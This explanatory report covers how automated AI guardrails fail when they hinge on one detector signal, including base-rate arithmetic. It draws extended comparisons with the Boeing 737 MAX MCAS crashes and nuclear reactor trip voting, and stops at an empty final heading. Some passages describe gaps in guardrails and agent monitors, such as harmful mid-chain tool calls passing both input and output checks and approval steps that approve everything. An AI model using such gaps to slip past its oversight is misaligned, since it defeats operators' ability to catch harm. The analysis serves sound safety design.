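# AI guardrails that act automatically on a single signal

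## What it means for a guardrail to depend on one signal

A guardrail is an automatic mechanism around an AI system that blocks, reroutes, stops or penalises when it detects something. Most guardrails around language models use classifiers, which are models that sort text into classes such as harmless and harmful. A large service receives far more requests than its staff could read, so many guardrails act without a person deciding first. Safety engineers have worked with similar automatic systems in aircraft and power plants for decades. They use the term "single point of failure" for a part whose failure alone can defeat the whole system. *The price of (single point) failure*, by the engineering consultancy Risktec, applies the term to the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software relied on one sensor.

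Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. A classifier first scores the question from 0 to 1 by how strongly it resembles the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. This score is the signal, the one detector output that determines whether the guardrail acts. The question scores 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90 that the operator set in advance, so the guardrail trips. The software cancels the answer and shows the student a refusal. This is a false trip, because the student only wanted to clean a bathroom safely. With slightly different wording, the question might have scored 0.88, and the answer would have gone through.

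According to TSPA, a professional association for trust and safety workers, a high threshold produces fewer mistaken flags but lets more real violations pass, which this report calls missed trips. An operator can also assign different actions to different scores. In TSPA's example, software removes a post that scores above 0.99, while a post between 0.8 and 0.99 waits in a queue for a human reviewer.

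### Kinds of guardrail, and what they do when they trip

An input classifier, like the one in the student's case, checks the request. An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. Developers can also put checks around an agent, a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands or cancelling orders. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, covers all of these, along with a pause in which a person approves or rejects a sensitive action. It also notes that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so a harmful tool call in the middle can get past both. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulates what the large providers offer, lists much the same kinds of checks, including Google filters whose blocking thresholds the customer can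 adjust.

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts a process once a count or measure passes a limit. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes one for organisations whose requests repeatedly score as high-risk. The organisation gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if such requests continue past a set period, usually seven days.

"Circuit breaker" is also the name of a training method that changes the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models to shift the internal representations behind harmful output away from their original direction, which interrupts the harmful answer. They used a second set of training examples to preserve the models' ordinary abilities. Here, "circuit breaker" always means the counting rule outside the model.

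The actions a guardrail triggers differ most in how hard they are to undo. The mildest is a delay. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and if these pass, the user has lost a few seconds. After a refusal, the user can rephrase and try again. Fallback, answering a flagged request with a less capable model, is harder to correct because the user gets an answer and has little reason to ask again unless the provider announces the switch.

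Stopping an agent can leave a job half done, with some files changed and others not. In OpenAI's software for building agents, the program that runs the agent raises an error and halts as soon as one check fails. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for a companion package, that package by default rejects a tool call that fails a check but lets the agent continue and explain the problem.

A ban is the hardest to reverse because the user depends on the company to restore the account. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to log in with the banned account and fill in a form, and a team at the company can then investigate. OpenAI lets app makers attach an identifier to each of their own users, and says it "cannot currently unblock" an identifier it has blocked for a high-confidence violation.

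### The definition and its two halves

A guardrail has single-signal dependence when one wrong signal is enough to cause a false trip, where it acts when it shouldn't, or a missed trip, where it fails to act when it should. A guardrail can have one of these weaknesses without the other. One that relies on a lone classifier has both. If a guardrail uses two detectors, its weaknesses depend on how the designer combines their signals.

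If either of two detectors can trip the guardrail, one mistaken flag blocks a harmless request, but a harmful request gets through only if both detectors miss it. If both must flag, one mistaken flag does nothing, but one miss lets a harmful request through. A cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only what it flags to a more careful one, behaves in this second way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose first stage can flag freely because its flags lead to a closer look and never directly to a refusal. However, the second stage never examines what the first stage fails to flag. Reactor engineers protect against both a single false signal and a single miss by voting, for example by tripping the reactor only when at least two of three channels signal a trip.

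A system with several detectors can still depend on a single signal for each hazard. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation found by any one guardrail in its package blocks execution by default. The sample configuration in the *Quickstart* has three guardrails, which filter web addresses, check for hate and violence, and check the answer for personal data. Any of the three can cause a false trip, but only one looks for hate, and if it misses a hateful message, the others offer no backup. An operator who adds guardrails in this way covers more hazards and creates more chances for false trips, but gets no second check on any hazard.

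A detector may also report nothing because it is broken. If a guardrail in this package fails to run, for example because someone mistyped a model name, the software by default reports that nothing tripped, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although in a factory or a reactor the phrase usually means that a broken part causes a stop. A strict setting raises an error instead. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI recommends stopping when the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. This prevents one kind of missed trip, but it also lets a single failed component halt legitimate work.

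### Three cases that test the definition

A guardrail can combine many rules and still depend on a single signal if all the rules read the same text. For example, a filter might have ten rules that check each message and trip when six agree. This protects against a fault in any one rule, but not against text that misleads many rules at once. A quotation from a crime novel may set off six rules, and a coded message may get past all ten. Counting repeated flags on one account has the same defect. If a classifier misreads toxicology questions, a toxicologist will accumulate many flags, and a circuit breaker will count the same error many times. In March 2021, the word "Memphis" in a tweet was enough to get a user suspended from Twitter for up to 12 hours, however many rules Twitter had. TSPA notes that the exact automation behind the suspensions remains unknown.

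Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this kind of overlap in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They made ten judges from five small language models, using two styles of prompt for each. The judges picked the better of two answers, and their picks were compared with trusted labels. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21, which left the ten judges with about as much independent information as 3.5 judges whose errors were unrelated, even when all ten agreed. The figure summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority is right, and choosing between answers is a different task from blocking requests. Ten rules applied to one message probably overlap more than five different models do.

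A guardrail with a human reviewer still depends on one signal if the reviewer approves everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a human in the loop as someone who keeps decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before they happen. If a classifier proposes bans and the reviewer approves every one, the approvals carry no information about who is guilty, and one wrong score still produces a wrong ban. The report calls the underlying habit automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. Software can also approve everything. The sample code in *Guardrails and human review* goes through the pending requests and approves each one. This code is meant to show the mechanism, but a developer who copied it unchanged would have an approval step that blocks nothing.

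A reviewer should disagree with the machine in the cases it gets wrong, and an operator can test this by slipping known errors into the queue. The rate of disagreement alone does not show whether the reviewer is doing the job. A low rate may mean that the machine is right most of the time, and overturning one case in ten at random would not help anybody.

The last case is an appeal that goes back to the model that made the decision. Even a perfect appeal can only shorten the effects of a false trip, because it comes afterward. If the model sees the same text again, it will tend to repeat its mistake. Hossain and colleagues tested something close to this by adding to a bank of judges one that differed from an existing judge only in the random seed of its training. The bank gained the equivalent of 0.11 of an independent judge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also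 cites earlier work in which model judges preferred their own output, which is another reason to doubt this kind of appeal.

The evidence conflicts on whether switching to another company's model reduces shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. Among the most capable models, though, Hossain and colleagues found error correlations of 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between models from the same company. New information is a better remedy. If the appeal includes the user's explanation or a record of earlier conversations, the decision no longer rests on the first text alone, even when the same model makes it. TSPA observes that platforms usually rely less on automation for appeals, because automating the safety net makes significant problems more likely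 to go unnoticed.

### How many trips are right

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the requests it flags if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It would flag 95 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 95 | 500 | 595 |
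| No trip | 5 | 999,400 | 999,405 |
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 595 trips, 95 are right, or about 16%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that trip the guardrail, 500 out of 999,900, or 0.05%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that do, 595 out of a million, or just under 0.06%. These two rates nearly coincide because nearly every request is harmless, and people confuse them easily. The share of trips that are right, which machine-learning papers call precision, is a very different number. With b for the base rate, meaning the share of requests that are harmful, c for the share of those that the classifier catches, and f for the false positive rate, it is

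b × c / (b × c + (1 − b) × f).

An operator can read the flag rate straight from the logs. People have to check a sample of trips to estimate what share were right, and they have to search the 999,405 requests that raised no flag to find the ones the guardrail missed. Published figures are therefore often flag rates. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, report 0.05% for their system on live traffic, which they define as the proportion of queries refused, rightly or wrongly. If the 0.05% in the example were a flag rate, there would be 500 trips in all, and with 95 of them right, the share of right trips would rise to 19%.

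Catching more harmful requests barely raises the share of trips that are correct. A classifier that caught all 100 would still be right in only 17% of its trips, while cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead would raise that share to about 66%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same point about computer break-ins. It describes a hypothetical site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, where each intrusion leaves traces in ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean that only two thirds of its alarms were right. Drawing on studies of plant operators, the paper suggests that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

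*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent re-arrest, uses the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate. For half of all trips to be right, this ratio must equal the number of harmless cases per harmful one. In the example, there are 9,999 harmless cases per harmful one, but the classifier's ratio is only 1,900.

Test results can hide all this, because on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same classifier would be right in more than 99.9% of its trips. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-safety service, therefore also computes precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful. *StepShield* (2026) reports that a monitor of AI agents with a 95.4% catch rate and a 5.6% false positive rate is right in 60% of its alerts "at realistic base rates". That 60% assumes a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue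 runs in the paper's test set. If one run in a thousand went rogue, fewer than 2% of the alerts would be right.

An average false positive rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect most. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers did better on both, but a working chemist would still get false positives far more often than the average user.

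The share of trips that must be right depends on what the guardrail does when it trips. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that if one interaction in a thousand is an attack, a fraud defence that passes 99.9% of honest interactions and stops 90% of attacks is right in 47.4% of its interventions. That may be good enough for a callback before a large transfer but too poor for cutting off routine calls. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* finds that when few users are hackers, acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all is useless. It studies policies that build in a waiting time. In the example, if each request came from a different person, refusals would briefly annoy 500 harmless users, while automatic bans on the same signal would shut those 500 out to remove 95 harmful ones.

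## The Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic safety system driven by one sensor

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a flight-control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), activated when it should not have. Each time, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was pointing too far up, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

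### From the vane to the tail

The sensor measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side of its nose. Each is a small vane that turns with the airflow.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s to save fuel, and had to mount them higher and farther forward to keep them clear of the ground. At high angles of attack, these engines tended to push the nose up further, and the pilot's control column became lighter to pull than the rules allow. Airliners rarely fly at such angles, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), but the rules still apply there, so Boeing added MCAS to meet them.

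MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose tended to drop. The vane's reading passed through an air data unit to a flight control computer. If the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the reading exceeded a threshold, the computer ran the motor that tilted the stabiliser. The motor moved it at 0.27 degrees per second, so the largest single movement, 2.5 degrees, took about nine seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

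The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on each flight, usually switching sides for the next. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites a count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

### Lion Air 610

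On October 28, 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement left vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and on the next flight it read about 21 degrees higher than the right vane. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser motor, reconnected it, saw the problem return and disconnected it again. The crew flew on to their destination, adjusting the stabiliser by hand with a trim wheel. The captain reported several warnings to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again the next morning with the same vane.

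That flight was Lion Air 610, from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, reported the flight-recorder data in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). As the nose lifted for takeoff, the captain's control column began to shake, the standard warning of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the plane's speed and altitude.

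When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They brought it back up with the trim switches, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly for the last few. By then the first officer was flying, and the recorder registered a force of 103 pounds on the controls. The aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

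On November 7, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for this kind of failure. The procedure included using the cutout switches and leaving them off. The FAA had concluded from the flight before the accident that an average crew with no warning could work out the problem. The order did not name MCAS.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

On March 10, 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi, its left vane reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The captain's column shook, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the flaps went up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed part of this movement. MCAS activated again, and he fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft still tended to dive because part of the first remained.

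The crew discussed the cutout switches and used them. This stopped MCAS, but it also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, leaving only the hand wheel. According to Curran, Kennings and Shin in *Analysis and Prevention of MCAS-Induced Crashes* (2024), the wheel takes 18 turns per degree, so undoing one full 2.5-degree MCAS movement would take 45 turns. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, and regulators grounded the MAX worldwide within days.

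In both accidents, one faulty angle-of-attack vane triggered MCAS, set off the column shaker and made the instruments disagree, so the crews faced what looked like several failures at once. Comparing the two vanes could have exposed the fault, but MCAS did not do this. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when the vanes differed, but the message worked only if the airline had also chosen an optional gauge, so many crews could not see it.

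### How severity sets the required reliability

Before an airliner can enter service, its manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and judges how bad each failure would be. The worse the failure, the rarer it must be. These are the customary limits for the three most serious classes:

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Less control or backup, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
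| Hazardous | A large loss of safety, possibly with serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion flight hours |

A fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, logs about a million hours a year. At these limits, it could have about ten major failures of a given kind a year, but only one catastrophic failure in about a thousand years.

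Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Curran and colleagues give the class as "hazardous", but the NTSB took "major" from Boeing's own safety analysis. A single broken part is allowed to cause a major failure, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the rating was too low to require a second sensor. FAA guidance for small aircraft, which the committee quotes, says that no single component's failure should cause a catastrophic failure.

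MCAS also became more powerful during development. The first version could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force (the extra load felt in a tight turn) were high. A faulty vane alone could not have set it off in level flight. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, because the stabiliser has less effect in slower air. The g-force condition did not apply at low speed, so the change removed the second signal and allowed a false activation to move the stabiliser about four times as far.

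An international panel of regulators later found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed version. Boeing had pilots try the new version in a simulator and kept the rating at major. It told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the change many times. But hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official agreed without knowing about the redesign.

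### Pilots as the second safeguard

The "major" rating depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, trim against it at once and, if it kept moving, follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models. In simulator sessions, Boeing found that a pilot typically reacted in about four seconds. In 2012, though, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in internal documents but did not report it to the FAA.

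Suppose the system activated falsely at the maximum rate allowed for major failures, once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep crashes below one in a billion hours, pilots would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 of those activations. The NTSB examined three flights with false activations, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to estimate a rate, especially since investigators examined them because of the crashes, but the result is hard to reconcile with one failure in 10,000.

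Boeing's tests also made the pilots' task easier than it would be in the air, because the company moved the simulated stabiliser directly without simulating the bad sensor that would cause the movement. The pilots therefore had no shaking column or conflicting airspeed readings to deal with. In a real failure, the vane that triggered MCAS would also cause these distractions for the pilots who were supposed to stop it, so MCAS and the pilots were not independent safeguards.

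The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. On all three flights, the crews reacted differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to reassess the MAX with all the alerts included, and that makers of other airliners do the same for their own aircraft. It also called for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit systems that show crews which problem to deal with first.

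In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email whether one faulty vane could make MCAS activate wrongly or whether the software checked the reading first. In June 2016, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. It did not shut down on either accident flight. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had discussed repeated MCAS activation caused by a faulty sensor and decided that crews could manage it.

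Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, a military refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column.

### The redesign

The revised software compares the readings from the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The differences on the accident flights, about 20 and 59 degrees, were far above this limit. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because air flows differently past the two sides of the aircraft, so even working vanes do not match exactly, and a tighter limit would switch MCAS off needlessly. A looser limit would let larger errors through.

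When the vanes roughly agree, the software smooths out fluctuations by taking the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle rises above the threshold, and the pilots' trim switches no longer reset it. A separate limit stops MCAS before the stabiliser overpowers the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column. Pilots can therefore hold the aircraft level with the column alone, even after a false activation.

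Comparing vanes does not help if the computer that compares them fails. During the review, Boeing and the FAA identified a very unlikely computer fault that pilots would have had to act on quickly. The two flight control computers now check each other's commands to the stabiliser and can block wrong ones.

By comparing two vanes, the software can detect that something is wrong but not which vane is at fault. If the left vane reads 25 degrees and the right reads 5, the left may be 20 degrees too high or the right 20 degrees too low. Averaging them would give 15 degrees, which is wrong in both cases. With a third vane, the software could follow the majority, much as reactor protection systems vote between channels.

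Boeing did not need majority voting among sensors because the MAX can fly safely without MCAS. FAA pilots confirmed in flight tests that they could continue and land after MCAS had failed completely, and other tests showed that the aircraft met the rules on stall behaviour with MCAS on or off. If MCAS failed to activate when needed, the control column would feel too light in a rare manoeuvre, whereas false activations had brought down two aircraft. Requiring both vanes to agree before MCAS can act makes false activations less likely but missed activations more likely. This would be a poor trade for a system such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, where a missed activation can be disastrous.

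The redesign still lets MCAS depend on one vane in some cases. If a vane's wiring breaks, the air data unit detects the failure and marks the reading invalid, and MCAS continues using only the other vane. The FAA accepted this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If one did occur, MCAS could still make only one movement, of at most 2.5 degrees.

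### A third measurement and the last word

Curran and colleagues point out that both vanes face the same weather and could give the same false reading, as two frozen vanes did on an Airbus flight in 2008. Comparing the vanes would not detect this error. The researchers propose a synthetic measurement, an estimate of the angle calculated from other flight data. Boeing's 787 has a system of this kind, but as of 2024 the company had not added one to the MAX.

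Their design makes two estimates of the angle of attack, one from the aircraft's motion through the air and the other from its lift, speed and altitude. If the estimates agree, the software compares each vane's reading with them and discards any reading that is too far off. Unlike a comparison between two vanes, this can identify the faulty one. If both vanes fail the test, MCAS receives no reading and does nothing.

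In computer simulations, this design avoided a crash in every sensor failure the researchers tried. They write that the estimates ensure that two similarly wrong vanes will never go unnoticed, but that claim is too strong. The estimates depend on other sensors, some of which feed the same air data units, so a shared fault could still make the estimates wrong. How much diversity a synthetic measurement adds depends on which instruments it uses.

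Curran and colleagues also object to how the redesign divides control between the pilot and MCAS. They argue that whichever one can always override the other becomes a single point of failure: the old MCAS could override a pilot who was right, and the new one can be overridden by a pilot who may be wrong. They simulated a pilot who pulled the nose up to 50 degrees and stalled the aircraft. With the old MCAS, the aircraft recovered if the pilot reacted within about 5.6 seconds. With the new one, which activates only once, the pilot had about 3.9 seconds. Their own design lets MCAS activate repeatedly, but only on readings that pass its checks, and it gave the pilot about 5.6 seconds again.

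These figures come from a simulated pilot and a reconstruction of MCAS based on public information. The paper also says the original system had no cutoff switch, although crews used one on two of the three flights. More seriously, the paper treats MCAS as stall protection, while the FAA says its purpose is to give the control column the required feel. The lost seconds are a weaker argument against the redesign if the aircraft does not need MCAS to recover from a stall.

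The objection to giving either side permanent control is more general, but it still partly applies to the proposed alternative. Curran and colleagues recommend that pilots still be able to switch off the system they propose, and they acknowledge that this may seem to contradict their original argument.

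## Reactor shutdown systems: how engineers vote between signals

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a safe limit. Like MCAS, it acts on sensor readings without waiting for a person, but it takes each important reading from several separate sensors and usually acts only when at least two of them agree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 12.1*, describes a common design. According to the manual, if the system were certain to fail, the risk of damage to the reactor core would be about 1,300 times as high at the Surry plant and 450 times as high at Sequoyah.

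### One pressure reading, from sensor to shutdown

In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the water around the fuel liquid far above its normal boiling point. A tank called the pressuriser holds the pressure near 2,235 pounds per square inch (psi), about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 10.2*, lists what happens as the pressure rises. At about 2,260 psi, valves begin to spray cooler water into the tank, which condenses some of the steam. At about 2,335 psi, relief valves let steam out. If the pressure still climbs past 2,385 psi, the protection system shuts the reactor down.

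Four transmitters measure this pressure, each in its own channel with its own power supply, cables and equipment rack. In each channel, an electronic switch called a bistable compares the reading with a limit of 2,385 psi. The bistable outputs a voltage while the reading is below the limit and cuts it off when the reading reaches the limit. The bistable thus turns a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no vote, as a threshold does with a classifier's score.

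All four votes go to each of two separate sets of logic circuits, train A and train B. When one channel loses its voltage, a contact opens in each train, but current still has a path through the remaining contacts. When a second channel loses its voltage, that path breaks. In each train, the coil holding the train's circuit breaker closed then loses power, and the breaker opens. The two breakers are in series on the line that powers the control rod drives. If either one opens, the drives lose power and the rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction.

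The system has two stages of voting, 2-out-of-4 among the channels and 1-out-of-2 between the trains. One wrong pressure reading can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. However, a fault in one train can drop the rods when no shutdown is needed, for example if someone tests the train incorrectly and its coil loses power. Such a fault cannot prevent a needed shutdown, because the other train can still drop the rods.

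A channel votes for shutdown by losing its voltage, so a cut cable or a dead power supply also counts as a vote for shutdown. According to the NRC, loss of input power is the most likely way for the system to fail, and the system is designed to enter a safe state when this happens.

The fourth channel matters because the same transmitters also guide the equipment that controls pressure in normal operation. Suppose channel I, which usually guides the controller, sticks at a reading that is too high. The controller responds by spraying water, which lowers the real pressure below normal. At 1,865 psi, the protection system should shut the reactor down to keep the fuel from overheating, but channel I still reads high and doesn't vote for a shutdown. If a second channel has also failed, the other two can still shut the reactor down. With only three channels, one working channel would remain, too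 few for 2-out-of-3 voting. The NRC manual states the general rule that if a failed protection instrument causes the emergency, the system must withstand another, independent failure.

### The single-failure criterion

Criterion 21 of the US General Design Criteria for reactors (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A) requires enough redundancy and independence that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function". If one event makes several parts fail, the regulations treat this as a single failure. For example, if four transmitters measured pressure through the same small pipe and ice blocked it, that would count as one failure, and the design would not meet the criterion.

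This part of Criterion 21 addresses missed trips. A 1-out-of-2 system meets it because either channel can trip the reactor if the other fails, but a 2-out-of-2 system does not because one failed channel blocks every trip. Criterion 21 sets no matching limit on false trips, so a plant could satisfy this part with a system that shuts down the reactor whenever any one sensor malfunctions.

IEEE, an engineers' association, publishes standards that detail how to check a design. Its *Application of the Single-Failure Criterion to Nuclear Power Generating Station Safety Systems* (2014), known as IEEE 379, sets out an acceptable method of analysis but leaves others to decide which systems must meet the criterion. The NRC conditionally endorsed an early version in 1973. The criterion itself is in a broader standard, IEEE 603, according to IEEE's latest guide on the subject (2024).

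To apply the single-failure criterion, an analyst assumes each failure in turn and checks whether the system still works. This is useful when data are scarce because the analyst doesn't need to know how often anything fails. But the method gives the same weight to a fault that happens every month and one that happens every thousand years, and it ignores the possibility of two unrelated faults at the same time. US regulators have begun to rely more on estimated probabilities. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the NRC's new licensing framework, Part 53, requires a systematic evaluation of risk and departs from standard assumptions such as the single failure.

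Another proposal would let applicants deviate from the General Design Criteria by justifying the deviation in their application instead of seeking a formal exemption. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's expert Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, supports this but warns that removing prescriptive requirements could accidentally introduce new weaknesses.

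### Testing one channel while the others stay on guard

A pressure transmitter stuck at the normal value of 2,235 psi appears to work until the pressure rises. Technicians routinely compare the four channels, but this check may not reveal the fault. They can find such faults only by testing.

Testing a channel more often makes it more reliable. If silent failures occur λ times a year and technicians test every T years, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The chance that the channel is dead when the plant needs it is about λT/2. For a channel that fails silently once in 50 years, that chance is about 1% with yearly tests and 0.25% with tests every three months.

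To test a bistable while the reactor runs, a technician first sets a switch that makes the channel vote for shutdown, then feeds in an artificial signal and raises it until the bistable trips. An alarm warns the control room if the technician skips the first step. Shutdown normally takes votes from two of the four channels. During the test one vote is already cast, so any one of the other three channels can complete a shutdown, and the 2-out-of-4 system becomes 1-out-of-3. This makes a missed shutdown less likely than usual and a false one more likely. If the technician instead bypassed the channel, removing its vote, the other three would form a 2-out-of-3 system.

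Criterion 21 also requires that taking a channel out of service not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the operator can show in another way that the system remains reliable enough. A system with four channels can easily meet this requirement. The instruments that measure neutrons at low power have only two channels, either of which can trip the reactor. Putting one of them in the trip position would cause a shutdown, so technicians bypass it instead, leaving only one that can trip the reactor.

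While technicians test the breaker in one of the two trains, a bypass breaker carries its current so that the rods stay up. If anyone tries to close both bypass breakers at once, both open, so nobody can disable both trains by mistake. In newer electronic systems, the tester checks every combination of votes with pulses too short for the breaker to react to. This cut the time for a logic test from four hours per train to about one.

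### Why a false shutdown counts as a cost

A false shutdown costs money and places demands on other safety equipment. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt plant loses $960,000 in sales for each day it stands idle. Radioactive decay also continues to heat the fuel after the rods fall, and the plant has to remove this heat whether or not the shutdown was necessary. The NRC's oversight programme has long tracked unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation as a measure of plant performance. This measure counts both justified and false shutdowns because both disturb the plant.

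Opening a pressurizer relief valve by mistake is dangerous because it lets reactor coolant escape. The NRC describes this as in effect a small loss-of-coolant accident. The designers therefore added an interlock, so one signal can open a valve only if a separate transmitter also reads at least 2,335 psi.

This is 2-out-of-2 voting, which the single-failure criterion rules out for shutting down the reactor. A failed transmitter can't open the valve, but it can keep the valve shut when it should open. The designers could accept this because there are two relief valves, backed up by the reactor trip at 2,385 psi and three spring-loaded safety valves that need no electronic signal.

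### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each channel has a probability p = 1% of staying silent when it should signal, and a probability q = 1% of signalling when nothing is wrong. Assume for now that the channels fail independently. An M-out-of-N system makes a false trip when at least M channels signal wrongly. It misses a real problem when fewer than M channels signal, which means at least N − M + 1 have stayed silent.

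If two independent channels each have a 1% probability of missing a real emergency (p) and a 1% probability of signaling falsely (q), 1-out-of-2 voting misses an emergency only when both channels miss it, with probability p², or 0.01%. It trips falsely when either channel signals falsely, with probability 1 − (1 − q)², or 1.99%. With 2-out-of-2 voting, the probability of a miss is 1.99% and the probability of a false trip is 0.01%.

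A 2-out-of-3 system misses if exactly two channels fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%.

The same formula with q in place of p gives its false trips. A 2-out-of-4 system still works with two dead channels, so it misses only if three or four fail:

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.000004, or about 0.0004%.

A two-out-of-four shutdown system trips falsely if at least two of its four channels signal wrongly. Six different pairs could do this, so if each channel independently has a probability q of 1% of signalling wrongly, the probability of a false trip is about 6q², or 0.06%.

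| Voting | Missed trip | False trip | What one wrong channel can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-out-of-1 | 1% | 1% | Either error |
| 1-out-of-2 | 0.01% | 1.99% | A false trip |
| 2-out-of-2 | 1.99% | 0.01% | A missed trip |
| 2-out-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% | Neither |
| 2-out-of-4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% | Neither |

Requiring two channels to agree reduces false trips but increases missed ones. With channels of a given quality, the only way to reduce both errors is to add more channels. Going from one channel to 2-out-of-3 makes each error more than 30 times rarer. But going from 2-out-of-3 to 2-out-of-4 makes only missed trips rarer, by a factor of 75. False trips double, because more pairs of channels could be wrong together. To reduce both errors again, the designer has to require more votes as well as add channels. In a 3-out-of-5 system, each error has a chance of about 0.001%.

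A technician testing one channel of a 2-out-of-4 system can either put it in the trip position or bypass it. The formulas give a 3% chance of a false trip with the channel in the trip position, about 50 times the usual figure, and a 0.0001% chance of a missed trip. With the channel bypassed, both chances are 0.03%.

### Failures that channels share

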